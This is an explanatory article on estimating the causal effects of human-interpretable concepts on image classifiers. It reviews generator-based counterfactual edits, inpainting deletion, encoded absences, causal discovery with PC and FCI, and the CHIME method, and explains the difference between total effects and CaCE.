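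Both estimates did better on the coloured digits. The researchers varied how far the colours differed from each digit's typical colour. Because there are ten classes, they measured the average absolute change in the ten probabilities. This can't exceed 0.2, because the largest possible change is one digit's probability falling from 1 to 0 while another's rises from 0 to 1. With the most tightly matched colours, the true effect was 0.094, Dec-CaCE was 0.097 and EncDec-CaCE was 0.099, while the conditional difference was 0.154. With the loosest match, the figures were 0.058, 0.061, 0.062 and 0.118, in the same order. Using a convolutional encoder in the generator, a type suited to images, brought the estimates 8–49% closer to the truth than a simpler encoder did.

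The blonde-hair results are harder to interpret because nobody knows the true effect. Goyal and colleagues chose StarGAN because it was known to change hair colour realistically, and they computed its estimate the same way as EncDec-CaCE, by comparing each real portrait with an edited one. The two estimates differ by at most 0.01, so the two generators' edits have similar effects on the classifier, but both estimates could be wrong in the same way. If both generators made faces more feminine while turning the hair blonde, the classifier would respond to both changes and the estimates would still match.

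### Why did EncDec-CaCE fall short?

EncDec-CaCE also missed about half of the effect on the coloured bars with a 99–1 split, estimating 0.30 when the true effect was 0.58. Goyal and colleagues don't explain why, but a likely reason can be inferred from later work on a similar generator. In *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models*, De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues (2023) found that flipping the label may not change a decoder's output when z comes from a real picture, even if it does when z is random.

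If the encoder stores the concept in z along with everything else, a photograph of a bathroom with a dog will produce a z that already contains the dog. Flipping the label to "no dog" then gives the decoder contradictory information, and it may draw the dog anyway. In that case, the classifier's score would barely change, and the estimate of the concept's effect would be too low. A random z would have less of this problem because it doesn't come from a picture with a dog.

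Blurry decoding seems a less likely cause. If the classifier responded less to blurry pictures, Dec-CaCE should be affected more than EncDec-CaCE, because it compares two decoded pictures, while EncDec-CaCE compares a decoded picture with a real one. The ignored label doesn't explain everything either, since EncDec-CaCE was accurate for the coloured digits. Counting how often the object disappeared from the decoded rooms would be a direct test.

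### Inferring the noise of a real picture

EncDec-CaCE is a simple version of Pearl's three-step procedure for counterfactuals. The first step, abduction, infers the noise that must have produced this picture, given its known concepts. For a portrait, the noise stands for everything the labelled concepts don't determine, such as the shape of the nose or the wall in the background. The second step, action, sets the concept to its new value. The third, prediction, runs the model again with the same noise. The edit can preserve only what abduction recovers, and a short latent vector loses much of the detail.

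To recover more, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues used a hierarchical autoencoder, which has many layers of latent variables. They also kept what the decoder missed. For each pixel, the decoder gives an expected value μ and a spread σ, and the real pixel x differs from the expected one by some number of spreads:

ε = (x − μ) / σ

Once the concept has changed, the decoder gives new values μ′ and σ′, and the edited pixel is μ′ + σ′ε. A freckle that the decoder failed to reproduce is still in ε, so it reappears in the edited portrait.

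They first tested this on handwritten digits with a known thickness and brightness. When they changed a digit into another one, a separate classifier recognised the intended digit 99.5% of the time, compared with 83.2% for an earlier autoencoder with the same training setting and 97.9% with a different one. With the same setting, the average error in brightness fell from 10.4 to 1.9.

A generator does not always change an image to match a new label. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues tested this on brain scans from the UK Biobank, a large health study, by changing the recorded sex and measuring how well a predictor could identify the new sex from the edited scans. The AUC, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, was about 0.82 after ordinary training. It rose to 0.99 after they trained the generator further, rewarding it when predictors could identify the new values in its edited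 scans. The size of that gain is uncertain because predictors of the same kind both guided the training and measured the result, so the generator may have learned changes that mainly affect the predictor.

More recent methods use diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time. A deterministic version can also run backwards, from a photograph to a noise pattern that would regenerate it. Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, run the model backwards with the photograph's true labels, change one label, and run it forwards again. The noise pattern mainly records the picture's layout, so they add a second encoder that summarises higher-level content, such as the person's facial features. The model receives this summary at every step of the forward run, an approach they call semantic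 abduction.

Diffusion models also tend to ignore labels, and the usual remedy is guidance. At each step the model estimates the noise twice, with and without the labels, and exaggerates the difference:

guided estimate = estimate without labels + ω × (estimate with labels − estimate without labels)

With ω = 1, this is the estimate with labels. A larger ω makes the requested change more visible but moves the picture further from the original. Rasal and colleagues measured both effects when adding or removing glasses in small CelebA portraits. Without the summary, raising ω to 3 increased the accuracy score for glasses from 94.1 to 99.3 out of 100, but the visual distance between the edited and unedited faces, where 0 means no difference, rose from 0.119 to 0.197. With the summary and the same ω, the accuracy score was 97.7 and the distance was 0.107.

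In mammograms, the same method removed 95% of the triangular skin markers and 92% of the circular ones. Classifiers can learn to associate these markers with cancer, as the melanoma classifier may have done with surgical ink, and removing the markers is useful for testing whether a classifier has done so.

Even a realistic edit may change something it should preserve. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) adapted an existing generator to X-ray collections with few labelled pictures. After edits to the direction from which the X-ray was taken, a classifier recognised the new direction in 99.6% of the pictures. It still recognised the patient's original sex in 94.8%, compared with 73.4% for a hierarchical autoencoder, but its answer for fluid around the lung matched the original label in only 72.6%. Some of those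 mismatches may be the classifier's mistakes rather than changes to the image, and anyone using such edits to explain a pneumonia classifier would need to know how many.

Rasal and colleagues point out that different versions of their model can fit the same photographs equally well yet infer different noise, and so produce different edited pictures. We can't tell from photographs alone, however many we have, which of these pictures is the right counterfactual.

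### How confounding returns through the generator

Generators can learn the same correlations that made the conditional difference misleading, because those correlations are present in the photographs they are trained on. In the invented collection of 1,000 photographs, cars had no effect on the classifier. A generator trained on that collection could still make cars appear to have an effect, by changing other things in the image when it adds or removes a car.

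A generator that learns this collection perfectly but receives only the label for cars will draw a bicycle in 82% of its pictures with a car and 18% of those without a car, as in the collection. Dec-CaCE will therefore equal the conditional difference, 0.512.

The generator could do this by storing a number u between 0 and 1 in its latent vector. It draws a bicycle if u is below 0.82 when there is a car, or below 0.18 when there is none. Removing the car removes the bicycle whenever u is between the two thresholds, which happens 64% of the time, so the generator behaves as if cars caused bicycles. Training it for longer wouldn't help, because it already reproduces the collection perfectly.

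Giving the generator the class label "bicycle" as well would solve the problem here. It would then draw both pictures in a pair with a bicycle or both without, and the score would not change. Access to the class label also explains much of Dec-CaCE's success in the tests with known effects, where the class was the only confounder and Goyal and colleagues gave their generator the class label. With a good generator, Dec-CaCE then amounts to back-door adjustment for the class, with generated pictures filling in the rare combinations. The tests show that a generator can fill such gaps, but they don't cover confounders that nobody has labelled.

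Real photographs contain many unlabelled confounders. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their generator might also add cars when generating bicycles, and they expect it to reduce confounding but not remove it. *Breaking the Spurious Causality of Conditional Generation via Fairness Intervention* (2022) reports that blonde hair in CelebA is correlated with gender and eyeglasses, but not clearly with smiling. A generator that is given labels for hair colour and gender, but not for glasses, could therefore change the glasses along with the hair. This would distort the estimate only if the classifier responded to glasses, and the explanation is meant to reveal whether it does.

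Editing tools that move a latent vector in a fixed direction have the same weakness. *Distributionally Generative Augmentation for Fair Facial Attribute Classification* (2024) describes how to find a direction for "smiling" much as TCAV finds a concept vector, but by training the linear classifier on latent vectors. If smiling and gender are correlated in the training portraits, the classifier's boundary depends partly on gender, so the edit changes both.

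Researchers can keep a correlated concept from changing by labelling it and holding the label fixed. In early experiments by Rasal and colleagues, changing a smile sometimes removed the person's hair or glasses. They then gave the generator labels for gender, lipstick, baldness and hats, and kept these labels constant during the edit. As with back-door adjustment, the relevant concepts must be labelled, and the generator must handle combinations that are rare or absent in its training data. *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution* (2019) gives the example of adding a moustache to a woman's face. The generator may fail to add the moustache, or may add it but remove features it associates with women.

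Guidance can cause unwanted changes even when the labels are available. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, show that guidance exaggerates every label, including those that should stay the same. In one of their examples, stronger guidance for a smile also made the person look older and added glasses. In mammograms, changing the density of the breast tissue made circular skin markers more prominent. They attribute these changes both to guidance and to correlations in the training pictures.

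To solve this, they use one value of ω for the concepts that should change and another for those that shouldn't. They tested this by changing the patient's sex in chest X-rays and measuring how much easier the other labelled attributes became to recognise. The AUC for these attributes rose by 10.7 points with ordinary guidance, 9.0 with a hierarchical autoencoder trained with predictors, and 0.6 with separate values of ω. When an edit exaggerates other attributes, a classifier's response to race, for example, could be mistaken for a response to sex. Using separate values reduces this problem, but only for concepts that have labels.

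Editing one part of the body can similarly change other parts of the image. In *Segmentor-guided Counterfactual Fine-Tuning for Locally Coherent and Targeted Image Synthesis*, Xia, Sinclair and colleagues (2025) found that changing the size of the left lung could alter the rest of the X-ray when an ordinary predictor guided the generator. Guiding the generator with a program that outlines each structure kept the changes local.

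Some designers want correlated concepts to change together. The generator in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) lets users switch concepts on and off while "respecting feature correlations". This helps produce realistic pictures, but CaCE requires those correlations to be broken. If the question is about a total effect, some accompanying changes are legitimate, and a concept graph can specify them, for instance that hair should turn grey with age. Correlations learned from photographs don't separate effects, such as hair greying with age, from mere associations, such as glasses being rarer among blonde people. Editors controlled by written prompts have the same limitation, and Xing and colleagues describe this kind of control as associative, not interventional.

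### Painting objects out

Deleting an object avoids much of this, because the edit leaves everything outside the object's outline alone. Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, automated the process with existing AI models. A multimodal language model looks at a photograph and lists the concepts in it, with no fixed vocabulary. A segmentation model marks the region of each concept, and an inpainting model removes one region at a time and fills the gap to match its surroundings. The classifier then scores the new picture. The effect of a concept k is the drop in the score of the class ŷ that the classifier originally predicted:

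effect of k = f_ŷ(original) − f_ŷ(picture without k)

OCCAM needs only the classifier's scores, so it also works on commercial systems whose internals are secret. Russo and colleagues compared it with CE-FAM, which finds concepts from a network's internal activations, on 15,380 photographs for each of three classifiers. OCCAM found at least one usable region in 99.6% of the photographs and CE-FAM in 82.0%. In ResNet50, a widely used network, removing a concept that OCCAM had found lowered the classifier's confidence by 47% on average, compared with 44% for CE-FAM. Removing the most influential concept in each picture lowered it by 94% with OCCAM and 84% with CE-FAM.

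A larger drop doesn't necessarily mean a better explanation, because removing a larger region usually destroys more evidence, and these comparisons don't correct for size. They also count any removal that raises the score as a drop of zero, which hides concepts that were lowering it.

Russo and colleagues did correct for size when they ranked concepts for classifiers that match pictures to text. Removing one of the three most influential concepts reduced the accuracy of one version of CLIP from 0.76 to 0.26, and removing all three reduced it to 0.08. The accuracy of SigLIP, a similar model, fell from 0.78 to 0.14, which they take as a sign that it relies on more widely spread evidence.

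Part of such a collapse may be trivial. In their macaw example, the listed concepts include "macaw" itself along with "eye", "beak" and "feathers", and removing "macaw" leaves a picture with no macaw in it. Their summary for the class reports very large drops for "parrot", "avian", "tropical bird" and "macaw". These names presumably refer to the same region, so these drops may be a single finding. The small drops for "beak" and "eye" are more informative because they suggest the classifier can recognise the bird without either.

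Inpainting also leaves traces. To check that these were not causing the drops, Russo and colleagues compared the edited and original pictures using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how much two collections of pictures differ statistically. The distances were very small (0.76 and 1.20 for the two collections they used). But two collections can be similar overall even if many individual pictures contain a smear that affects the classifier. Removing regions of the same size that don't contain the concept would be a more direct control. The inpainting model can also add evidence when it fills the gap, because it has learned what usually belongs there, and a car's shadow may remain after the car is removed.

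Even perfect deletion measures something slightly different from CaCE, because it uses only pictures that already contain the concept. In the example where a car raised the bicycle score by 0.2 in scenes with a bicycle and by 0.1 in scenes without one, the CaCE was 0.15. If 82% of the scenes with cars had bicycles, deleting the cars would give an average effect of 0.82 × 0.2 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.182.

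### Concepts that cannot be deleted

OCCAM discards a concept if the segmentation model can't find a region for it. Age, night time and light quality affect the whole picture, so they have no region to cut out. Sometimes the model finds a region anyway, which can be more misleading. Russo and colleagues report that "youth" is one of the main concepts behind SigLIP's recognition of volleyball. The inpainting model presumably removed a young person or a face, not youth itself. To measure the effect of youth, one would have to make the same players look older, which again requires a generator.

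A classifier can also respond to the absence of a concept. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) defines an encoded absence as a case where adding a concept to the picture lowers a unit's activation. This needs only a negative connection from a unit that detects the concept, and a source of positive activation when the concept is missing. Encoded absences are useful for telling similar classes apart. A picture is more likely to show an Irish setter if it has a setter's features and lacks a spaniel's. But pictures of setters don't contain spaniel snouts, so deleting things from them would never reveal that the classifier responds to the absence of a spaniel snout.

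Hesse and colleagues instead added material to pictures, testing networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each unit in a late layer, they took the 100 pictures that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a random corner of each. In VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch, and 0.94 with a patch chosen because it strongly suppressed the unit. Pasting alone therefore doesn't explain the fall to 0.94. The pattern was the same in a vision transformer, a newer type of network, but the difference was much smaller, with averages of −0.18 for random patches and −0.24 for suppressing ones.

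They then showed that this can matter in medicine. In a public collection of skin pictures, coloured patches often appear next to benign lesions. They built an exaggerated version in which every benign training picture had a patch and no malignant one did, then trained a network with a penalty that discouraged it from using the patch as evidence for "benign". On pictures without patches, the network identified 88% of the malignant lesions. When they added patches to the malignant lesions, it identified only 17%. The network had apparently learned to treat a missing patch as evidence of cancer.

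A second penalty, which also discouraged the network from using the patch as evidence against "malignant", raised that figure to 43%. Hesse and colleagues conclude that the bias is gone, because the network's accuracy on pictures without patches matched that of a network trained on unbiased data. But their network identified 88% of malignant lesions without a patch, so adding a patch cut its success rate by about half.

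The malignant pictures had no patches, so a deletion method would have had nothing to remove from them. CaCE covers this case because it also includes pictures that lack the concept. Estimating it therefore requires adding concepts as well as removing them.

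## How are effects estimated from human labels and a causal graph?

Researchers can also estimate effects without editing any images. They label the concepts in a collection of images, run the classifier on each one, and record the results in a table with a row for each image, a column for each concept and a column for the classifier's output. A causal graph of the columns shows which concepts to hold fixed when comparing, for example, images with and without cars. This comparison is standard back-door adjustment. Getting the graph is harder. Some researchers draw it from their knowledge of the subject, while others try to infer it from the table, which is called causal discovery.

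### Inferring a graph from a table

Causal discovery relies on different graphs implying different patterns of association. In the invented collection of 1,000 photographs, suppose the lighting also shifts the bicycle score slightly, so that the score isn't just a copy of the bicycle label. Cars and the score are associated overall, but not among the pictures with a bicycle or among those without one. If cars affected the score directly, some association would normally remain within each group. Its absence is evidence that the graph has no arrow from cars to the score.

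The PC algorithm, a classic method that Sani and colleagues describe, applies this reasoning to every pair of variables. It starts with a line between each pair and deletes the line if the association disappears at fixed values of some of the other variables. Here it would leave car — bicycle — score. Three ways of adding arrowheads to these lines fit the table equally well:

car → bicycle → score

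car ← bicycle → score

car ← bicycle ← score

More photographs wouldn't help us choose between these three graphs, because they all imply the same independences. The remaining possibility, car → bicycle ← score, implies a different pattern, because two unrelated causes can become related once we know their shared effect. For example, rain and a lawn sprinkler may be unrelated, but if the grass is wet and it hasn't rained, the sprinkler was probably on. Similarly, cars and scores would be associated only among pictures with the same bicycle label, which is the reverse of what the table shows.

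A classifier's output can't change what is in the photograph, so researchers can rule out every arrow from the output to a concept. This eliminates car ← bicycle ← score. In the two remaining graphs, bicycles affect the score, but the direction between cars and bicycles is still unknown. In fact, neither causes the other. The kind of scene affects both, but the table has no column for it, and the PC algorithm assumes that no common cause is missing.

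The algorithm also assumes faithfulness, meaning that every independence in the data reflects a missing arrow. This fails if a concept raises the score by one route and lowers it equally by another, because the concept would then appear to have no effect. It can also fail when one variable determines another. If the bicycle alone determined the score, cars and bicycles would be independent among pictures with the same score, and the algorithm could delete the line between them.

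### Allowing for unlabelled concepts

Photographs nearly always contain relevant things that nobody labelled, so Sani and colleagues use a related algorithm, fast causal inference (FCI), which allows for unmeasured common causes. They give it the concept labels and the classifier's predictions, and rule out arrows from the predictions to the concepts. The resulting graph can have four kinds of relation between a concept and the predictions.

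| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| concept → output | The concept affects the output, directly or through other concepts |
| concept ↔ output | The concept does not affect the output, but something unlabelled affects both |
| concept o→ output | The concept affects the output, or something unlabelled affects both, or both are true |
| no edge | The two are independent at fixed values of some of the other labelled concepts |

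If the table had columns only for cars and the score, FCI would draw cars o→ score, because those two columns can't show whether cars affect the score or merely accompany something that does. An analyst who assumed no confounding would report the conditional difference, 0.512, as the effect of cars. FCI's result is less informative but correct. FCI graphs never give the size of an effect, so researchers have to calculate it separately.

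FCI can sometimes rule out a hidden common cause. Suppose we add the bicycle labels and know that bicycles don't bring cars into a street. Cars are associated with the score overall, but not among pictures with the same bicycle label. If only a hidden cause linked bicycles to the score, bicycles would be like the wet grass, and cars would be unrelated to the score overall. If bicycles affected the score and also shared a hidden cause with it, cars would be associated with the score among pictures with the same bicycle label. Neither is the case, so FCI would draw a definite arrow from bicycles to the score.

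The method can also show that a concept is not a cause. Sani and colleagues tested this on 5,000 artificial pictures containing horizontal bars, vertical bars, circles and rectangles. They labelled each picture 1 or 0 by a random rule in which only vertical bars and circles made a 1 more likely. Rectangles were more common in pictures with circles or horizontal bars, but had no influence on the label. A network trained on the pictures predicted the label correctly 81% of the time, about the best possible given the randomness in the rule.

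The researchers then ran FCI without the column for circles, to simulate a concept that had not been labelled. FCI correctly marked vertical bars as a possible cause of the output and drew a two-headed edge between rectangles and the output. It could do this because horizontal bars made rectangles more likely, so if rectangles affected the output, horizontal bars would too. But among pictures with the same vertical-bar label, horizontal bars were unrelated to the output, so something unlabelled had to explain why rectangles were associated with it. Without a concept like the horizontal bars, FCI usually could not determine whether rectangles affected the output.

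### Birds and chest X-rays

Sani and colleagues also applied FCI to two networks trained on real images. One sorted birds into nine groups, such as sparrows, and classified 87% of its test pictures correctly. Each picture had 312 yes-or-no labels for features such as eye colour and wing shape. Many combinations of these labels were rare or absent, so the researchers merged the labels into 26 broader attributes, for example by grouping red, yellow and orange as warm colours. They also discarded some pictures from the larger groups to make all nine roughly equal in size, which left 3,538 for the analysis.

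The researchers ran FCI on 50 random resamples of the data and counted how often each attribute appeared as a cause (→) or possible cause (o→) of the prediction. Wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape did so most consistently. To avoid tests based on very few pictures, they never held more than four attributes fixed at once. The algorithm could therefore have kept a false edge if removing it required holding five attributes fixed.

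The other network detected pneumonia in chest X-rays. The analysis used 120 X-rays with pneumonia and 119 without, labelled for seven findings that a program extracted from radiologists' reports. In 100 resamples, the findings that most consistently appeared as causes or possible causes were effusion, infiltration (abnormally dense lung tissue) and atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue). Sani and colleagues found this reassuring, because all three are clinically relevant to pneumonia.

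There are several reasons to doubt that the result describes the network. The researchers chose the 119 comparison images because their reports listed no findings, so all seven labels should be 0 for each image. Any other difference between the two groups, such as the type of scanner, would be associated with the findings. If the scanner affected the network's predictions, the findings would be associated with those predictions even if the network did not use them. FCI allows for such confounding, and the edges from the three findings did vary between → and o→, but the stability counts treat both kinds of edge alike.

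The network had also been trained on most of the same X-rays. With fewer than 200 training images, it could have memorised many of the diagnoses, and its predictions would then nearly match them. In that case, the graph would show which findings accompany pneumonia rather than which ones the network uses. Either way, rare findings had little chance of appearing as causes, because the algorithm treats a failure to detect an association as evidence that there isn't one.

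Sani and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't check their graphs, because nobody knows the true causes of these networks' predictions. They suggest editing X-rays to add or remove a finding and seeing whether the prediction changes. This was mostly a hope when they wrote in 2020, but image generators can now make such edits with some success.

### From highlighted regions to effects: CHIME

*CHIME*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology (Biswas, 2022), presents a method that also estimates the size of each effect. (The thesis dates from August 2022, although its title page has 2020.) Biswas, Corti and colleagues (2022) published a shorter version under the same title that October. The method doesn't require a labelled collection, because paid workers name whatever the network seems to be looking at.

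The network first classifies a sample of pictures. A technique called SmoothGrad then produces a heat map for each picture by adding noise to it and highlighting the pixels to which the predicted class is most sensitive. Crowd workers name what they see in the highlighted region, including the object, its colour, its shape and, if only part of the object is highlighted, the part. They can choose from suggestions or type their own words. Of the 60 workers recruited, 58 completed the task, producing 565 annotations of 275 pictures. Only one worker saw each picture.

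Biswas then corrected the spelling, removed meaningless entries and merged similar names, changing "light green" to "green" but keeping "olive" separate. Combining the annotations for each class gave a table of each picture's concepts and the network's prediction for it.

CHIME can take the graph over these concepts from a fixed template, in which an object affects its colour and shape, and all three affect the prediction. It can also infer the graph with a causal discovery method called CDS, which examines two variables at a time. CDS treats X as the cause of Y if the shape of Y's distribution varies less across values of X than the shape of X's distribution varies across values of Y. Because CDS never holds a third variable fixed, it can't detect a common cause. In the graph it produced for one network, rectangular, round and oval shapes cause the colour green, which Biswas admits is hard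 to interpret.

The next step is to estimate effects by linear regression, holding fixed the concepts that the graph identifies as confounders. Estimating the effect of a colour requires holding the object fixed, but when estimating the effect of an object, the colour is allowed to vary because the object partly determines it. Biswas calls this an intervention, although the method doesn't involve changing any images or rerunning the network.

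The last step would answer what-if questions about single pictures, using equations such as

prediction = a × object + b × colour + noise

colour = c × object + noise

After estimating a, b and c, one could work out the noise for a particular picture and calculate what the prediction would have been if the bed had been red. Biswas describes this step but didn't implement it.

### Did CHIME find the planted biases?

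To test CHIME, Biswas trained networks on sets of pictures with known biases, drawn from a collection of kitchen utensils photographed on plain backgrounds. In the colour-biased set, for example, most of the dinner cutlery was bronze on a black background. The shape-biased set linked each class to simple shapes, such as rectangular handles. Biswas trained the small SqueezeNet and the much larger Inception V3 until they classified about 95% of the pictures correctly. The table gives the five largest effects that CHIME estimated for Inception V3 with the template graph.

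| Planted bias | Class | Largest estimated effects |
|---|---|---|
| Bronze cutlery, black background | Dinner cutlery | bronze 0.74, black 0.32, knife 0.22, butter knife 0.20, brown 0.18 |
| Silver and black slices, olive background | Fish slice | spatula 0.48, blue 0.47, guitar keychain 0.40, gold 0.30, fish knife 0.22 |
| Silver spoons, yellow background | Teaspoon | teaspoon 0.62, green 0.46, yellow 0.43, spoon 0.39, bronze 0.22 |
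| Rectangles | Dinner cutlery | dark goldenrod 0.51, red 0.27, white 0.25, blue 0.18, knife 0.16 |
| Rectangular handle, square head | Fish slice | steel 0.53, khaki 0.30, square 0.29, butter knife 0.22, beige 0.18 |
| Rectangular handle, round head | Teaspoon | grey 0.25, khaki 0.20, rectangular 0.17, tablespoon 0.15, olive 0.15 |

CHIME found both planted colours for the cutlery and the yellow background for the teaspoons, but not the olive background for the fish slices. Blue appeared in a few pictures that Biswas had added as noise, and some fish slices looked like guitar keychains. The shape results are weaker. "Square" and "rectangular" appear for two of the classes, but always ranked below colours, and "rectangle" had an effect of only 0.09 for the cutlery. CHIME mostly missed the planted shapes in SqueezeNet. Biswas suggests that people find shapes harder to name than colours.

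Even a perfect score on this test wouldn't show that CHIME separates causes from correlations. Because the networks classified nearly all the pictures correctly, any colour common in one class and rare in the others would also be associated with the predictions. A simple conditional difference would probably have identified the bronze and the yellow too. A better test would use a network whose predictions are known not to depend on a concept that predicts the class, like those Goyal and colleagues trained on the 60–40 split of coloured bars.

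CHIME also produced some impossible estimates. Biswas trained networks on three insect classes from ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers find difficult, often because other objects dominate the picture. For Inception V3, the estimated effect of "dog" on the prediction "mantis" was 1.27. A prediction coded as 0 or 1 can't change by more than 1 on average, so the regression must have extrapolated beyond the data.

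Small samples probably contributed to this. The 58 workers each annotated five pictures, 290 in total, and Biswas explained eight networks with three classes each. If the work was spread evenly, each network had about 36 pictures, or 12 per class. Many of the named objects, such as a clock or a drinking fountain, may have appeared only once or twice, which is too few to separate their effects from those of everything else in the pictures.

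### Three further tests

To measure accuracy, Biswas took the five concepts with the largest effects for each class, found ten pictures of each concept on Google Images, and checked whether the network assigned them to that class. With only objects and colours as concepts and the template graph, the expected class was the network's top prediction for 41% of the pictures and among its top two for 74%. Across all versions of CHIME, these figures ranged from 34% to 41% and from 68% to 74%. Random guesses would score 33% and 67%, because each network had only three classes, but Biswas considers the accuracy satisfactory.

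The causal verification test compared pictures of the five strongest concepts with pictures of the five weakest. The network should predict the class more often for the strong concepts, and with the template graph it did so in 57% of cases for SqueezeNet and 43% for Inception V3. With CDS, the figures were 50% and 38%. A meaningless ranking of concepts would score about 50%, or slightly less because ties counted as failures. The thesis gives an error of about 4 points for the 57%, but Biswas and colleagues give 13 points in the conference version, which would make the 57% indistinguishable from chance.

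Biswas points out that the search results may be partly to blame. A search for "colour green" returns charts containing many other colours, and the results for the colour-biased Inception V3 were especially poor. If so, the tests are only weak evidence against CHIME, but they don't support it either.

For the coherence test, Biswas used a program to pair similar pictures and checked whether workers had used the same names for them. The average overlap was about 0.2, where 0 means no names in common and 1 means identical lists. This score is hard to interpret because the program matched pictures mainly by colour, and only 16 of the 45 pairs checked showed similar objects. Workers may also have used different words for the same thing, but with one worker per picture, Biswas could not measure how often.

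The choice of graph also affected the results. The template and CDS gave similar rankings of the leading concepts for some classes, but unrelated or even reversed rankings for others. Where the rankings disagree, they can't both be right, and without a known true effect there is no basis for choosing between them.

### When labels depend on the prediction

Because CHIME asks workers only about highlighted regions, a concept can be labeled in one picture but not in another that also contains it. This can make a concept appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose a network classifies 50 of 100 pictures as "mantis", and half the pictures in each group contain a cup, so the cup is unrelated to the prediction. In the "mantis" pictures with a cup, the mantis is sitting on it, so the heat map highlights both. In the other pictures, the heat map highlights something else. Workers will record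 25 cups, all in pictures classified as "mantis". Of the 75 pictures without a recorded cup, 25 were classified as "mantis". The estimated effect of the cup is 1 − 0.33 = 0.67, when the true effect could be zero.

This also undermines the assumption that the output can't cause a concept, because the prediction affects whether a cup in the photograph is recorded in the table. Causal discovery would then start from a false premise. The bird labels in Sani and colleagues' experiment avoid this problem because people made them without reference to the network. In CHIME, asking workers to label every picture for the same list of concepts would avoid it too. Someone would first have to draw up the list, and the heat maps could help with that.

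Biswas mentions other limitations. An estimate of the effect of removing "rectangular" assumes that the objects in the picture could stay the same, which is doubtful. "Green" covers many shades, and the network may respond to them differently. A linear regression may also poorly approximate a highly non-linear network, and the concepts that people name may not be the ones the network uses.

### What labels can and cannot replace

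Labelling has several advantages over editing. The pictures are unedited, so the network can't be reacting to a smear or an unrealistic face created by editing. An auditor also needs only a record of past predictions, whereas even OCCAM, the deletion method of Russo and colleagues, must run the classifier on new pictures. Labels can also distinguish concepts that occupy the same part of a picture. Sani and colleagues compared their graphs with LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods that highlight influential pixels. LIME and SHAP could show that a bird's wing mattered, but not whether the network used its shape or its pattern.

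The main disadvantage is that two classifiers with the same outputs on the collected pictures will produce the same table, however differently they work. If 99% of horizontal bars and 1% of vertical bars are red, a network that uses only colour and one that uses only orientation will agree on 99% of the pictures. Only the remaining 1% can reveal the difference, whereas changing the colour of a single bar would reveal it. Researchers who can run a classifier on any picture have much less reason to rely on observation than medical researchers, who often have to because experiments on patients would be unethical or too expensive.

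A regression that adds up separate effects, like CHIME's, can also miss concepts that work in combination. If a network recognises a bedroom from either a bed or a pillow, removing only one of them doesn't change the prediction. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, address this by erasing sets of concepts and searching for the smallest sets that matter to the prediction.

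Bjøru and colleagues combined labels with image editing. They used the CelebA labels to learn a graph of how concepts such as age and grey hair affect one another. Where the direction of an arrow was unclear, they used a large language model to choose it, within constraints they set. An image generator then edited the portraits in line with the graph, and the classifier scored the edited images. This directly measures how the edits affect the classifier's output. The graph is still uncertain, because it depends on arrow directions supplied by the language model and on the assumption that the concepts have no hidden common causes.

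Other researchers build causal graphs from features that a program finds inside a network, which avoids the need for labels. Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg did this for image classifiers in 2018, using autoencoders to compress the network's activations into features that people could interpret. *Beyond the Black Box* (2025) applies causal discovery to features inside image generators, showing, for example, how features for an ear and a mouth contribute to a cat's face. People still have to work out what each feature means, and Sani and colleagues found that automatically extracted features often don't correspond to anything a person could name or change.

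*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead builds the graph into the classifier. The model predicts the concepts at the start of the graph from the input, then calculates each later concept, and finally the class, from its direct causes. The arrows into the prediction therefore describe how the model works by design and don't have to be inferred from its outputs. This approach requires building a new classifier, and the arrows between concepts could still differ from the real causal relationships.

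## What is the effect of a concept that changes other concepts?

Ageing turns hair grey, so "the effect of age" on a face classifier can mean two things. It can include the change in hair colour that comes with age, or it can be the effect of age with the hair left as it is. The two can differ a lot, as an invented classifier that scores portraits for "old" shows. Half the people in the portraits are old. Grey hair occurs in 60% of the old people and 10% of the young ones. The average score depends on both concepts:

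| | Hair not grey | Hair grey |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Old | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If everyone were old and their hair colour changed accordingly, 60% would have grey hair and the average score would be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.78. If everyone were young, 10% would have grey hair and the average score would be 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.14. The difference, 0.64, is the total effect of age. A concept's total effect is the change in output when the concept changes and the concepts it affects change as a result.

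CaCE keeps each person's hair the same when age changes. Across all the portraits, 35% of people have grey hair. Age raises the score by 0.4 for them and by 0.5 for everyone else, so the CaCE of age is 0.65 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.465. Both numbers are correct, but they measure different effects.

### When is a correlation between concepts a bias?

The plain conditional difference for age is also 0.64, because the score averages 0.78 for the old people in the portraits and 0.14 for the young ones. It equals the total effect because nothing in this example causes both age and the score. Adjusting for hair colour would instead give the CaCE, 0.465.

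The conditional difference overstates the effect of grey hair. People with grey hair have an average score of 0.843 and others 0.254, a difference of 0.589. Most people with grey hair are old, and their age also raises the score. Turning hair grey raises the score by 0.4 for young people and 0.3 for old people, so its average effect is 0.35. Grey hair changes no other concept here, so its total effect and its CaCE are the same.

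The correlation between age and grey hair therefore biases an estimate of the effect of hair, but contributes to the total effect of age. Its role depends on the concept graph, a directed graph that shows which concepts cause which. Different graphs can give different effects even when the portraits, labels and scores are the same. Suppose age and grey hair went together only because one magazine had supplied portraits of old, grey-haired politicians and another had supplied portraits of young, dark-haired actors. Changing someone's age would then not change their hair, and the total effect of age would be 0.465. If someone drew the arrow backwards, from hair to age, the total effect of grey hair would be 0.589 instead of 0.35.

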